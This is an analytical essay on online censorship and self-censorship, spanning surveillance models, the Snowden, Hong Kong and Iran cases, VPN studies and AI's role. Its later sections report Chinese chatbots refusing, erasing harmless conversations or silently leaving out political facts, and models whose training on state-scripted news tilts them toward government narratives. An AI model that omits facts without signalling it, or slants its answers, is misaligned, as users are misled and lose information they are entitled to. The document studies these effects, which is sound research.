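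A journalist can protect a source by checking a leaked document and reporting the facts in his own words, but readers then have to trust him. Murong's screenshots convinced people because anyone could see that they came from Weibo's own system, but that also meant Weibo knew exactly which page the leaker had opened.

Newsrooms can at least protect the way leaks reach them. TechCrunch ended its article on the dataset by inviting tips through the encrypted messaging app Signal and through SecureDrop, a system for sending files to journalists anonymously. SecureDrop relies on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Geedge helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, including Signal, Tor and other tools for getting round the filters, so the technology exposed by the leak also makes future leaks harder to send.

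Legal protection depends on the country. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in many fields, or who go public when the official routes fail or are too risky. If an employer punishes such a worker, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. That helps a worker sacked because of a model's guess, for much the same reason that the government's silence helped Glukhin in Strasbourg. But the directive doesn't cover classified information. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, limits governments' power to force journalists to name their sources or to put spyware on their devices, though courts can authorise exceptions. Neither law prevents an employer from reading its own access logs.

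Liu had no such law to rely on. He thought the two screenshots could put him in prison for up to three years, and the million characters of orders for eight or ten. He kept the second collection on servers abroad and told nobody, including his wife. When Chinese cities began checking people's phones for health codes in 2020, he worried somebody would search his, and took his family to Beijing to catch one of the last flights to Los Angeles. He published the files after he got there.

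## Surveillance and self-censorship

Liu Lipeng left China partly because he was afraid somebody would search his phone, although nobody had. The same fear makes people censor themselves, saying less than they want to because they expect punishment. Self-censorship helps censors by leaving them nothing to delete, and researchers can't count the posts that people decided not to write.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of one authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, and a population whose members would each like to criticise the authority to some degree.

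### How much to say

Each person has two traits. Desired dissent, δ, is how strongly he would criticise the authority if it were safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as strongly as possible). Boldness, β, is how much he values speaking his mind compared with avoiding punishment. He chooses his expressed dissent, a, between 0 and δ inclusive.

The authority has three settings. Tolerance, τ, is the level of dissent it lets pass. Severity, ψ, is how hard it punishes anything above that level. Surveillance, ν, is how closely it watches, from 0 to 1. The chance that it notices a person's dissent is

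ν + (1 − ν)a

Without surveillance this is simply a, because louder dissent is easier to notice. With perfect surveillance the authority notices everything.

Suppose a post accusing the headmaster of theft counts as 0.9 and the lobster cartoon as 0.25. Raising surveillance from 0 to 0.375 increases the chance of noticing the accusation from 90% to 94%, and the cartoon from 25% to 53%. The accusation would probably have been noticed anyway, so surveillance makes the most difference to mild and ambiguous dissent, which includes a lot of satire and coded speech.

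People's responses depend on the type of punishment. Under uniform punishment, the authority imposes the same penalty, ψ, for any level of dissent, a, above its tolerance, τ. Under proportional punishment, the penalty is ψ(a − τ), so it grows with the offence, like a speeding fine.

Uniform punishment makes moderate critics censor themselves while extreme ones keep talking. With τ = 0.2, β = 2, ψ = 1 and ν = 0.2, anyone whose desired level of dissent is between 0.2 and 0.5 cuts it to 0.2, which is safe. Anyone who wants to go above 0.5 doesn't hold back, since holding back a little would not reduce the punishment. Someone who wants to dissent at 0.6 keeps doing so until surveillance (ν) reaches 0.5, then drops straight to 0.2.

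Proportional punishment does the opposite. People with mild complaints make them in full, while strong dissenters tone theirs down. Daymude and colleagues show that a person in this situation says no more than

½ × [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)]

or retreats to τ if the formula gives less than that. The table uses τ = 0.2, β = 2 and ψ = 4.

| Surveillance (ν) | Chance of noticing the cartoon | Said by a parent who wants to say 0.25 | Said by a parent who wants to say 0.9 |
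|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 48% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.375 | 53% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At 0.375, someone who goes slightly over the limit has a 50% chance of being noticed. Multiplying that chance by a severity of 4 gives 2, which equals the person's boldness, so going any further isn't worth the risk.

The strong dissenter retreats gradually. The parent with the cartoon doesn't change his behaviour until surveillance reaches about 0.29, and by 0.375 he has given up everything above the limit. A ruler who judged his cameras by the number of cartoons would see no effect from the first three-quarters of the increase.

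The cut-off also depends on a person's boldness. With the same tolerance and severity, someone with a boldness of 1 retreats completely once surveillance reaches about 0.06, while someone with a boldness of 3 does so at about 0.69. In a mixed population, mild dissent would therefore decline gradually over a wide range of surveillance levels. It would stop suddenly only if people were very alike or punishment were uniform.

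Daymude and colleagues assume that China and Russia punish proportionally and severely. Their example of the low-level dissent that survives is the Chinese meme of "lying flat", a mild protest against overwork that spread in 2021. They also predict more self-censorship in Russia than in China, because Russia's newer filtering equipment allows deeper surveillance. That prediction holds all else equal, which will be hard to do when comparing two real countries.

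### Rulers who move in small steps

In the model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating nothing, watching everything and threatening a penalty that even the boldest person won't risk. Then nobody speaks, so the authority never has to punish anybody.

Few rulers know how bold their people are or could introduce such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that starts with moderate settings and adjusts them. In each round, which represents days or weeks, it changes one setting at random by a small amount. It undoes the change if the sum of total dissent and the total punishment it hands out goes up.

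A simple case shows why boldness matters. Suppose 1,000 people each have a desired dissent of 0.5, and an authority watches everything, tolerates nothing and punishes uniformly. Each person speaks as long as the penalty is less than their boldness multiplied by their desired dissent. If everyone's boldness is 2, that limit is 1. With no penalty, the authority's cost is 500. A penalty of 0.05 silences nobody and raises the cost to 550, so the authority goes back to no penalty. A penalty of 1 would cut the cost to zero, but the authority never gets that far because each small increase before that point raises its cost. If everyone's boldness were only 0.08, the first small increase would silence them all.

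The full simulations had 100,000 people with varying traits. In one run with uniform punishment and an average boldness of 2, the authority relaxed until it allowed everything, then tightened, and had suppressed nearly all dissent by round 5,000, or almost 14 years at one round a day. Under proportional punishment, populations with an average boldness below about 1.2 soon fell silent, while the authority still tolerated bolder ones after 10,000 rounds. Daymude and colleagues conclude that people willing to bear punishment early may keep an authority moderate, and they quote the historian Timothy Snyder's advice, "Do not obey in advance".

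The advice to defy a ruler early only protects people if he moves in small steps and turns back when those steps hurt him. Beijing, by contrast, enacted Hong Kong's national security law and brought it into force on the same day. The advice is also hard to follow, because the people who defy the ruler early are punished while everybody else shares the benefit.

Early defiance also works only if punishing people is expensive. The Santa Fe Institute news release *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) gives the example of a platform that has to hire moderators. Software removes much of that expense. If punishment cost the authority nothing in the case above, its total cost would be 500 at any penalty below 1. The simulated authority keeps any change that doesn't raise its costs, so the penalty would drift up and down until it reached 1, and everyone would go quiet.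 The model already treats surveillance as free, which was unrealistic when secret police had to read letters but is becoming less so.

### What the model leaves out

People in the model know the authority's settings, which is unrealistic, but Daymude and colleagues show that the same formulas apply when people act on their own estimates. A vague law can therefore silence people as effectively as a strict one. If the authority tolerates 0.2 but people think it tolerates 0.1, those who don't dare exceed the limit will keep to 0.1.

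A more serious problem is that everyone in the model decides alone, and one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others are speaking. In reality it often does. Police who can fine 1,000 people a day will catch half of 2,000 offenders but only 1% of 100,000. Without this safety in numbers, the model can't produce the chain reactions that Kuran described. In a preliminary test, Daymude and colleagues let people move towards the average of their neighbours, and this almost always pulled the boldest towards silence. But that tested imitation, whereas people may join a crowd because it makes them safer.

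The total silence in the model also requires people to believe the authority's threats. If everyone believes a president's threat to jail anyone who mocks him, he never has to jail anyone. If 100,000 people mock him anyway, he has to find cells for all of them or back down.

The model leaves out people who support the authority and might report their neighbours. It is also largely untested. As the Santa Fe Institute explains, nobody can observe what people would have said without the authority, so the researchers offer real events that fit their predictions. These examples are weak evidence because the researchers chose them, though two come from studies with data.

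### Wikipedia after the Snowden leak

In June 2013 newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about the agency's online surveillance. The surveillance was already going on, so any change in people's behaviour after the reports came from what they now believed about it.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, looked for such a change in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The 415 people who rated these subjects online said they would be more inclined to avoid them if they knew the government was watching. He then fitted one trend line to the articles' monthly views from January 2012 until the disclosures and another to the views from then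 until August 2014, and measured the gap between the lines.

Views of the terrorism articles immediately dropped by more than 30%, or by just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15%, which leaves about 10 percentage points that might be due to fear. Monthly views of the terrorism articles had been rising before June and declined afterwards, while articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, showed no such change. An earlier study had found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms.

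The US Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to rebut this evidence when Wikipedia's parent foundation sued the NSA. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that views of the terrorism articles had peaked in April and were already falling in May, before Snowden's leaks. The Boston Marathon bombing in April might explain the peak. He also found no long-term decline in data up to 2018. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost, pointed out that Penney had counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones.

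Salzberg was paid to find faults, and Penney disputed them, but the drop in May is a problem for the study because it came before its supposed cause. A small, short-lived chill is plausible, but the evidence for a lasting one is poor. These readers also had little reason to expect punishment, so the study can't show how people behave when they expect it.

### Hong Kong's Twitter users

Police arrested at least 100 people under Hong Kong's national security law in its first six months, at least 24 of them on charges involving speech. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) asked whether Twitter users in the city responded by deleting old posts and avoiding politics in new ones.

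For the old posts, the study took archived 2019 tweets by users who gave their location as Hong Kong and checked in 2022 whether the tweets still existed. It did the same for three other cities and for a random sample of users with a stated location.

| Users | Accounts since made private | Accounts since deleted | Tweets deleted from accounts still public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 8.9% | 14.9% | 34.1% |
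| Taipei | 11.1% | 11.9% | 33.9% |
| New York | 5.5% | 10.4% | 28.6% |
| Tokyo | 7.3% | 14.3% | 27.9% |
| Random sample | 6.6% | 14.3% | 15.0% |

Hong Kong users deleted more than twice as many tweets as users in the random sample, but so did users in Taipei, and those in New York and Tokyo came close. Wang and Mayer suggest that people in Taipei may also fear the law, which applies to speech outside Hong Kong, but that wouldn't explain the deletions in New York. More likely, the random sample differed from the city samples in some other way, which makes the cities the better comparison. Hong Kong's deletion rate was only about six percentage points higher than those of New York and Tokyo.

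About 36% of the Hong Kong tweets that mentioned sensitive subjects had become inaccessible, a higher share than in the other cities. But 56% of all Hong Kong tweets had too. If the two figures are comparable, users weren't singling out political posts.

The evidence on new posts is better. Wang and Mayer collected about 7 million tweets that 1,500 Hong Kong users posted between January 2019 and mid-2022, and searched them for terms that Chinese chat apps censor. The share containing such terms rose until the national security law passed, then fell steadily and did not recover. The share about games, pop music and similar subjects stayed about the same. Tweets about COVID-19 also kept declining, even in March 2022, when Hong Kong had its worst wave, while tweets about it from users elsewhere generally rose and fell with local infections. Perhaps people in Hong Kong had also grown wary of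 discussing COVID-19, another subject that mainland censors disliked.

The fall in political tweets may be partly due to the end of Hong Kong's enormous 2019 protests, since people talk less about protests once they end. The sample also left out accounts that their owners had deleted or made private before August 2022, and those owners may have been the most frightened users. Still, the timing of the fall and the steady level of tweets on other subjects make self-censorship the best explanation for at least part of it. An earlier study of Turkish users after the failed coup of 2016 also found more deletions and fewer sensitive tweets.

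In the model's terms, the law lowered tolerance and raised severity, so the study doesn't test the effect of surveillance alone. Daymude and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Penney in which personal legal threats and knowing for certain about government surveillance deterred people more than laws did.

### Hijab cameras in Iran

Iranian law requires women to wear "Islamic hijab" in public but does not define it precisely, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in custody after police detained her for allegedly dressing improperly. Security forces reportedly killed more than 550 people in the protests that followed. By April 2023 the authorities were using cameras to find unveiled women, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Resorts to Security Cameras, Ostracism to Deter Unveiled Women*.

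The system could act quickly. Emily Blout, in *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women* (2025), describes a woman who walked through a historic square during the New Year holiday in 2024 with her scarf round her neck. Within fifteen minutes she received a text message telling her to correct her clothing. Her father received one too, and rang to tell her she had put the whole family in danger.

Many women kept defying the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of the technology, and add that the cameras didn't stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime put down that uprising with live ammunition, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

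But the state also stopped using some of its tools. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reports that the warning messages ended and the morality police disappeared from the streets after Iran's twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Gulf News' *War, economic pressures mount as hardliners push hijab enforcement, risking fresh unrest* reports that a tougher law, with heavier penalties and more surveillance, had already stalled when the Supreme National Security Council intervened. Officials seem to have feared another revolt like the one in 2022. The camera in the Isfahan square had identified the right woman, but the government was unwilling to punish everyone it could identify.

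*Iran's New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025), from the Center for Human Rights in Iran, describes how the authorities shifted from street patrols to closing businesses that serve unveiled women and prosecuting their owners, especially outside Tehran. The use of undercover agents and electronic surveillance was also increasing, so the messages may have stopped while surveillance continued. A café owner has a livelihood to lose and may not care much what his customers wear, so the authorities can frighten him with far less effort than it would take to fine all his customers.

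Enforcement has varied since then. In spring 2026 a student told Al-Monitor (2026) that the rules were tighter in Mashhad, a city with a major shrine, while a Tehran housewife said more women were "putting their fear aside each day". On 19 July the authorities closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran. In August, CP24's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026) reported that defiance was still widespread, especially among the young.

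Iran shows that surveillance alone can't end defiance when punishment is uncertain and many people act together. But it is a poor guide to what will happen to satire and coded speech, because women in Tehran can see how many others have taken off their scarves, and censors can't hide this from them. When a cartoon is deleted within a second, the person who posted it can't tell whether anybody else posted one.

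### The panopticon bluff

In the late eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a circular prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any cell without the prisoners knowing which. Because they might be watched at any moment, prisoners would behave as if they always were. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which governments and technology companies portray AI as all-seeing, so that people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor.

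In the model, a ruler can suppress dissent by exaggerating surveillance. If the true level of surveillance in the table's example is 0.1 but everybody believes it is 0.375, they all retreat to 0.2, and the ruler gets the same silence he would get from nearly four times as much surveillance. If they learned the truth, the strong dissenters would go back up to about 0.32. China's internet regulator has openly advertised its surveillance, telling users in 2015 that "the cyber police are right by your side".

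Anastasopoulos and Lian think such bluffs are fragile because the obedience they produce is largely preference falsification, in which people hide what they really want, and people lose their fear once they see the system fail. They cite the red health codes in Henan and the cameras in Tehran as examples, along with psychological research showing that people trust an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. They advise democracies to publicise such failures.

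The advice may sometimes backfire. The research they cite concerns people deciding whether to rely on an algorithm's judgement, which is different from fearing the police who use it. The red codes in Henan also worked as officials intended. A depositor who learned about them would have reason to be angry, but also to think that his phone could stop him at any station. False alarms could frighten people too, because somebody who sees a neighbour punished for a harmless joke may avoid saying anything close to what is banned. If Penney is right, the Snowden leak, which exposed surveillance to curb it, discouraged some people from reading Wikipedia.

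Publicity is most useful where people overestimate what the state can do. For written messages, the state's abilities are catching up with what people believe, because a platform can use a language model to read every post. A government with such a platform would not need to bluff about reading posts. It might still be bluffing about punishment, as Iran's government partly was, and people can find that out only if some of them are willing to test it.

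## Visible censorship, silent censorship and flooding

A parent who overcomes his fear and posts the lobster cartoon still needs other people to see it. Censors can keep it from them instead of acting against him. This usually causes less trouble, because people don't complain about missing a cartoon they have never heard of.

Molly Roberts, King and Pan's co-author, divided online censorship into three tools in her doctoral thesis, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014). Fear is the threat of punishment for saying or spreading something. Friction makes information take more time, money or effort to reach, for example through slow connections or blocked websites. Flooding buries it under other material. If the school's invoices leaked, the police could warn parents not to share them (fear), the page could take three minutes to load (friction), or the education bureau could fill the school's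 hashtag with photographs of sports day (flooding).

Fear works only if people know about the threat, while friction and flooding work best when nobody notices them. Friction can go unnoticed because a page may also load slowly for ordinary technical reasons.

Readers in China have had less to fear than writers. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that officials had prosecuted people who spread blocked material widely, but had never charged anyone merely for browsing a blocked website. Tools for getting round the Great Firewall cost from nothing to $25 a month, but even that small cost kept most people out, and only 1–8% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

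Readers will go after blocked information if the benefit they expect from it, b, outweighs the trouble of getting it, c. Friction raises c. Silent censorship keeps b low because readers don't know what they are missing. A block that everyone notices can raise b.

### The Instagram block of 2014

The best-known way censorship backfires is the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes people curious about it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Roberts and a colleague found a different kind of backfire, which they called the gateway effect.

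On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, reportedly to keep out pictures of police using tear gas. Researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that were tagged with locations in mainland China. The average number of people in the sample who posted each day fell by 47% after the block, from 6,368 to 3,376. Anyone still posting from the mainland had to use a virtual private network (VPN), which gets round the firewall by routing traffic through a computer abroad.

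Many of the people who stayed on Instagram had only just got a VPN. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before to sixth on the day of the block. The researchers estimated that between 8 and 16 million people bypassed the firewall to keep using Instagram. That range is a guess that depends on other guesses, such as the share of users who tag their location.

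Suppose setting up a VPN takes 10 units of effort, and someone values banned news at 1 unit and Instagram at 12. He won't set up a VPN just to get the news. Once the government blocks Instagram, he sets one up to get it back, and reading the banned news then takes almost no extra effort.

New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose about sixfold on the day of the block. The protests probably didn't cause the increase, because sign-ups hadn't jumped when the protests began and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were tweeting about Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages on the Tiananmen massacre, although those counts include readers outside China.

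Some of this effect lasted. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter in the week after the block. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, these newcomers were roughly half as likely as other users to discuss his death, but about three times as many of them did so as would be expected from a normal week's sign-ups.

The block cut Instagram's daily users by almost half, but it backfired elsewhere because it was sudden, Instagram had no good Chinese substitute, and the government didn't punish people for using VPNs. Officials had avoided a sudden block of Google by slowing it down for years before blocking it completely in 2014. A crisis can have a similar effect without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the epidemic led people who were following the news closely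 to sensitive subjects unrelated to the epidemic.

### Free access that students ignored

Chen and Yang tested whether cost was the main obstacle to reading banned news in a study of 1,800 university students in Beijing. From late 2015, they gave some of the students a free, fast and reliable VPN for 18 months and recorded which foreign websites they visited. For the first four months, they also encouraged a random subset to visit foreign news sites, first with newsletters about the sites and then with four quizzes. Students earned $2.50 for a right answer, which they could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

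According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, nearly half of the students given only free VPN access never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news. Fear of the authorities probably doesn't explain this, because the students knew that the service logged their browsing, and 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it at least once to visit pornographic sites.

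The encouraged students read the *Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. They had come to trust foreign news outlets more, which suggests that they had underestimated the news that the firewall blocked.

Reading the news also made them more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan on studying abroad. On a ranking that combined all the outcomes, the median student who received both access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a modest shift over 18 months. Little of the knowledge spread. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that giving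 many more students free access would not spread enough information to threaten the censorship system, but that giving all of them both access and encouragement would.

These were students in the capital, and the plans they reported may not have led to anything. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that low demand protects censorship, because the researchers randomly assigned what each student received. It also limits what we can conclude from the Instagram case, since having a VPN did not by itself lead students to political news. The students didn't miss the *New York Times* because they had never had it, whereas Instagram's users had lost something they already loved.

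A visible block can create demand. In April 2016, during the experiment, China blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of Chinese leaders. Students who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the magazine's website.

### Messages that vanish

Outsiders noticed the attempt to suppress Xi and Putin's conversation about living to 150. Reuters withdrew its video after a copyright takedown request (The Intercept, 2025), but the clip kept spreading on foreign platforms. Inside China, public posts about "150 years old" surged before censors suppressed them, so some people had time to see the posts and notice their removal.

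The censorship of the WeChat joke about immortality was much harder to notice. In Law's account, the sender could tell that something was wrong because the undelivered message still appeared in his desktop app but had disappeared from his phone. Someone with only the desktop app would have assumed that the message had arrived. Another user tested the same phrase and found that WeChat blocked it too. Law relies on these two users' reports, so the case can't show how often this happens.

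Readers can notice a deletion only if they saw the post first, so faster censorship is less visible. If 200 people an hour read a post and a human censor deletes it after five hours, 1,000 people could notice that it has gone. If software deletes it within a second, probably no reader will. If a filter blocks a private message before delivery, only the sender could notice.

It may also mislead him about his colleague. If he sent the joke to find out whether the colleague agreed with him, he may take the silence for disapproval or fear, when the colleague never saw the joke. Enough of these silences could make critics feel more alone than they are, even if the police threaten no one.

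### Chatbots that leave things out

A search engine that hides a page still returns other pages, which a suspicious reader can compare, but a chatbot usually gives one answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in February 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured what Chinese chatbots leave out by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. Many of the questions concerned events censored on social media or people whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked. Pan and Xu generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

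When researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as the arrest of the journalist Gao Yu in an answer about her. DeepSeek's answers failed this test about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese, failed about 8% of the time, within the American range. One Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", and didn't mention the Great Firewall. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons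 technology. This error might be censorship or an ordinary mistake, since models also invent things on subjects they have little information about.

Companies may have deliberately restricted these models, or the models may simply have learned from Chinese text that censors had already cleaned. Pan and Xu offer three reasons to think that the training data isn't the whole explanation:

- **Language.** If censored Chinese text were the cause, questions in English should largely avoid the problem. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.
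- **Subject.** On 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about Xi Jinping or the 1911 revolution, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller.
- **Timing.** ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Its academic origins might also explain the difference.

The comparison by language is the most convincing. The comparison by subject makes a general lack of skill an unlikely cause, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers checked that the 30 topics were easy to find on Baidu, so Chinese training data on them would be plentiful, and a model with gaps elsewhere in its data would show the same pattern. Pan and Xu acknowledge that they can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, but other evidence suggests it did. Ablove and colleagues caught filters outside the models blocking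 answers, and the internet regulator announced in 2025 that companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content.

Refusals are visible, as when American models decline to write satire. A user who gets an apology knows that the chatbot won't discuss something, but an answer that leaves out the Great Firewall gives no sign of the omission. Pan and Xu expect this to matter most for people who know little about politics, since informed users often ask such questions only to test the system.

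Users sometimes notice a filter because it blocks harmless requests. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall when it erased the whole conversation, including the ticket information, apparently because Mao had come up. She told Truex that nobody knows how often politics disrupts ordinary requests like this. A more accurate filter would make fewer such mistakes, so users would have fewer chances to notice it.

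### State media in the training data

Flooding used to take a lot of people. Members of China's "50 cent army", many of them government employees, posted comments to distract the public. Language models can now write such comments for almost nothing. Models also learn from online text, so a government that publishes enough of it can influence the answers of chatbots it doesn't control.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages used to train language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese pages, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was much higher among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, reaching 24% for one search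 term. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who removed state media sites would miss most of them.

To see what such text does to a model, the researchers took Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, and continued its training on one of three sets of documents:

1. news articles that the government had scripted
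2. other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates
3. a random selection of other Chinese web pages

They then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with the original model's. After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was the more favourable to the government in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. The researchers also asked whether China was an autocracy, after retraining on 64,000 documents. The original model and the one retrained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the one retrained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

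The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was, and many of the differences may have been small. A model that knew little Chinese was also easy to sway. Waight and colleagues got similar results with a newer Llama model, but they can't see how commercial developers train their models.

They therefore tested commercial models indirectly, by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers tended to be more favourable to a government in its own country's language if the press there was less free. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the main tests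 on current models and found the same pattern.

People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China even when nobody censors or scripts them, which would also produce these results. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt reduced this problem in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* by asking the same questions in two scripts, the simplified characters of the mainland and the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described their festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but in traditional characters it described mass detention and genocide. People in Taiwan and on the mainland would disagree about some things even without censorship, but it is hard to believe that they would differ this much.

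Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. It could become deliberate, and Roberts told Truex that Russia has already put up websites hoping developers will collect them. Truex thinks Chinese readers know the *People's Daily* is a party newspaper and allow for its bias. They can't do that when a chatbot repeats the newspaper's claims without naming it.

### The limit on attention

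Pan is less worried than many researchers about machines flooding the internet with persuasive text. She told Truex that people have only so much attention, and a government still has to get them to look, however much text models produce. She also doubts that the persuasive effects researchers measure in experiments will hold outside them, where people hear from many sources at once.

This is a good reply to the fear that governments will talk people into supporting them, but because people's attention is limited, flooding can succeed without persuading anyone. Suppose there are 10,000 posts about the school, 100 of which discuss the invoices, and a parent reads 50 at random. He has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 100. If the education bureau adds 90,000 posts about sports day, his chance falls to about 5%, even if he finds them all boring.

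But parents don't read at random. If a friend forwards the invoices, the other 90,000 posts make no difference. On a platform, what parents see depends on the ranking algorithm, which may push down posts that nobody opens. Flooding should therefore be better at keeping people from finding information by chance than at keeping it from people whose friends pass it on.

People who ask a chatbot may not see the posts at all. Roberts compares this to the era when a few television channels supplied most people's news and governments could easily win them over. China blocks ChatGPT, so most people there will ask DeepSeek or another domestic model. Pan agrees that whoever controls a handful of widely used models would have a great deal of power. She is encouraged that Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone can download them and retrain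 the model to answer more freely. Retraining takes skill, suitable hardware and some idea of what the model is leaving out, though.

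## What rulers lose when criticism disappears

A platform that deletes the lobster cartoon hides it from other parents and from any of the headmaster's superiors who would have wanted to know about the school's food. Scholars disagree about whether AI worsens the superiors' loss of information or makes up for it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thought AI would make up for the loss of criticism. In a 2018 essay he argued that the desire to concentrate all information in one place was the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, but "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". He thought software could use everybody's data to work out what people wanted. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued instead that AI would distort dictators' decisions.

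### Posts that nobody writes

The best-known evidence for the second view comes from Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he argues that rulers face an "authoritarian data problem": repression makes people hide their opinions, which removes the examples that AI would need to learn from. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, and Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, a newsletter by the writer Cory Doctorow, describe an earlier version of Yang's experiment. It went roughly as follows:

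1. Yang took 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the COVID-19 epidemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. They stood for what people say when they aren't afraid.
2. He scored the posts with a model that a real Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content.
3. He simulated different levels of repression, in which people withheld sensitive posts or disguised their views, and examined how well AI performed with the data that remained.
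4. He also simulated a crisis, in which people stopped hiding what they thought.

AI became less accurate as repression increased, and its accuracy fell furthest during the crisis, when a ruler would need it most. Adding more posts of the same kind made almost no difference. Posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter helped significantly, but accuracy was still much lower than with uncensored Chinese data.

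More data didn't help because a larger sample reduces only random error, and the people in it still have the same reason to lie. Suppose 30% of people are unhappy with their government and nine in ten of them hide it. A pollster who asks 1,000 people will find about 30 who admit to being unhappy, or 3%. If he asks a million, he will find about 30,000, which is still 3%. Twitter helped because its users had less reason to lie.

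The experiment has some weaknesses. YY and the Wuhan police were already acting against talk of the illness by 1 January 2020, so the early posts weren't free of censorship. If the boldest posts were already missing, Yang may have underestimated the damage. The experiment also treated the answers from the company's model as correct, so it couldn't count any dissent the model missed. And people don't always reveal their true views in a crisis, since someone who had praised the government for fear of the police may start denouncing it for fear of the crowd.

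### Models that have read foreign text

Yang's experiment dates from 2023, and censors can now use LLMs, which are trained on text from many countries before anyone gives them a censored post. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models might learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples. Yang's results also suggest this, because the Twitter posts that improved his system are the kind of text an LLM may already have been trained on.

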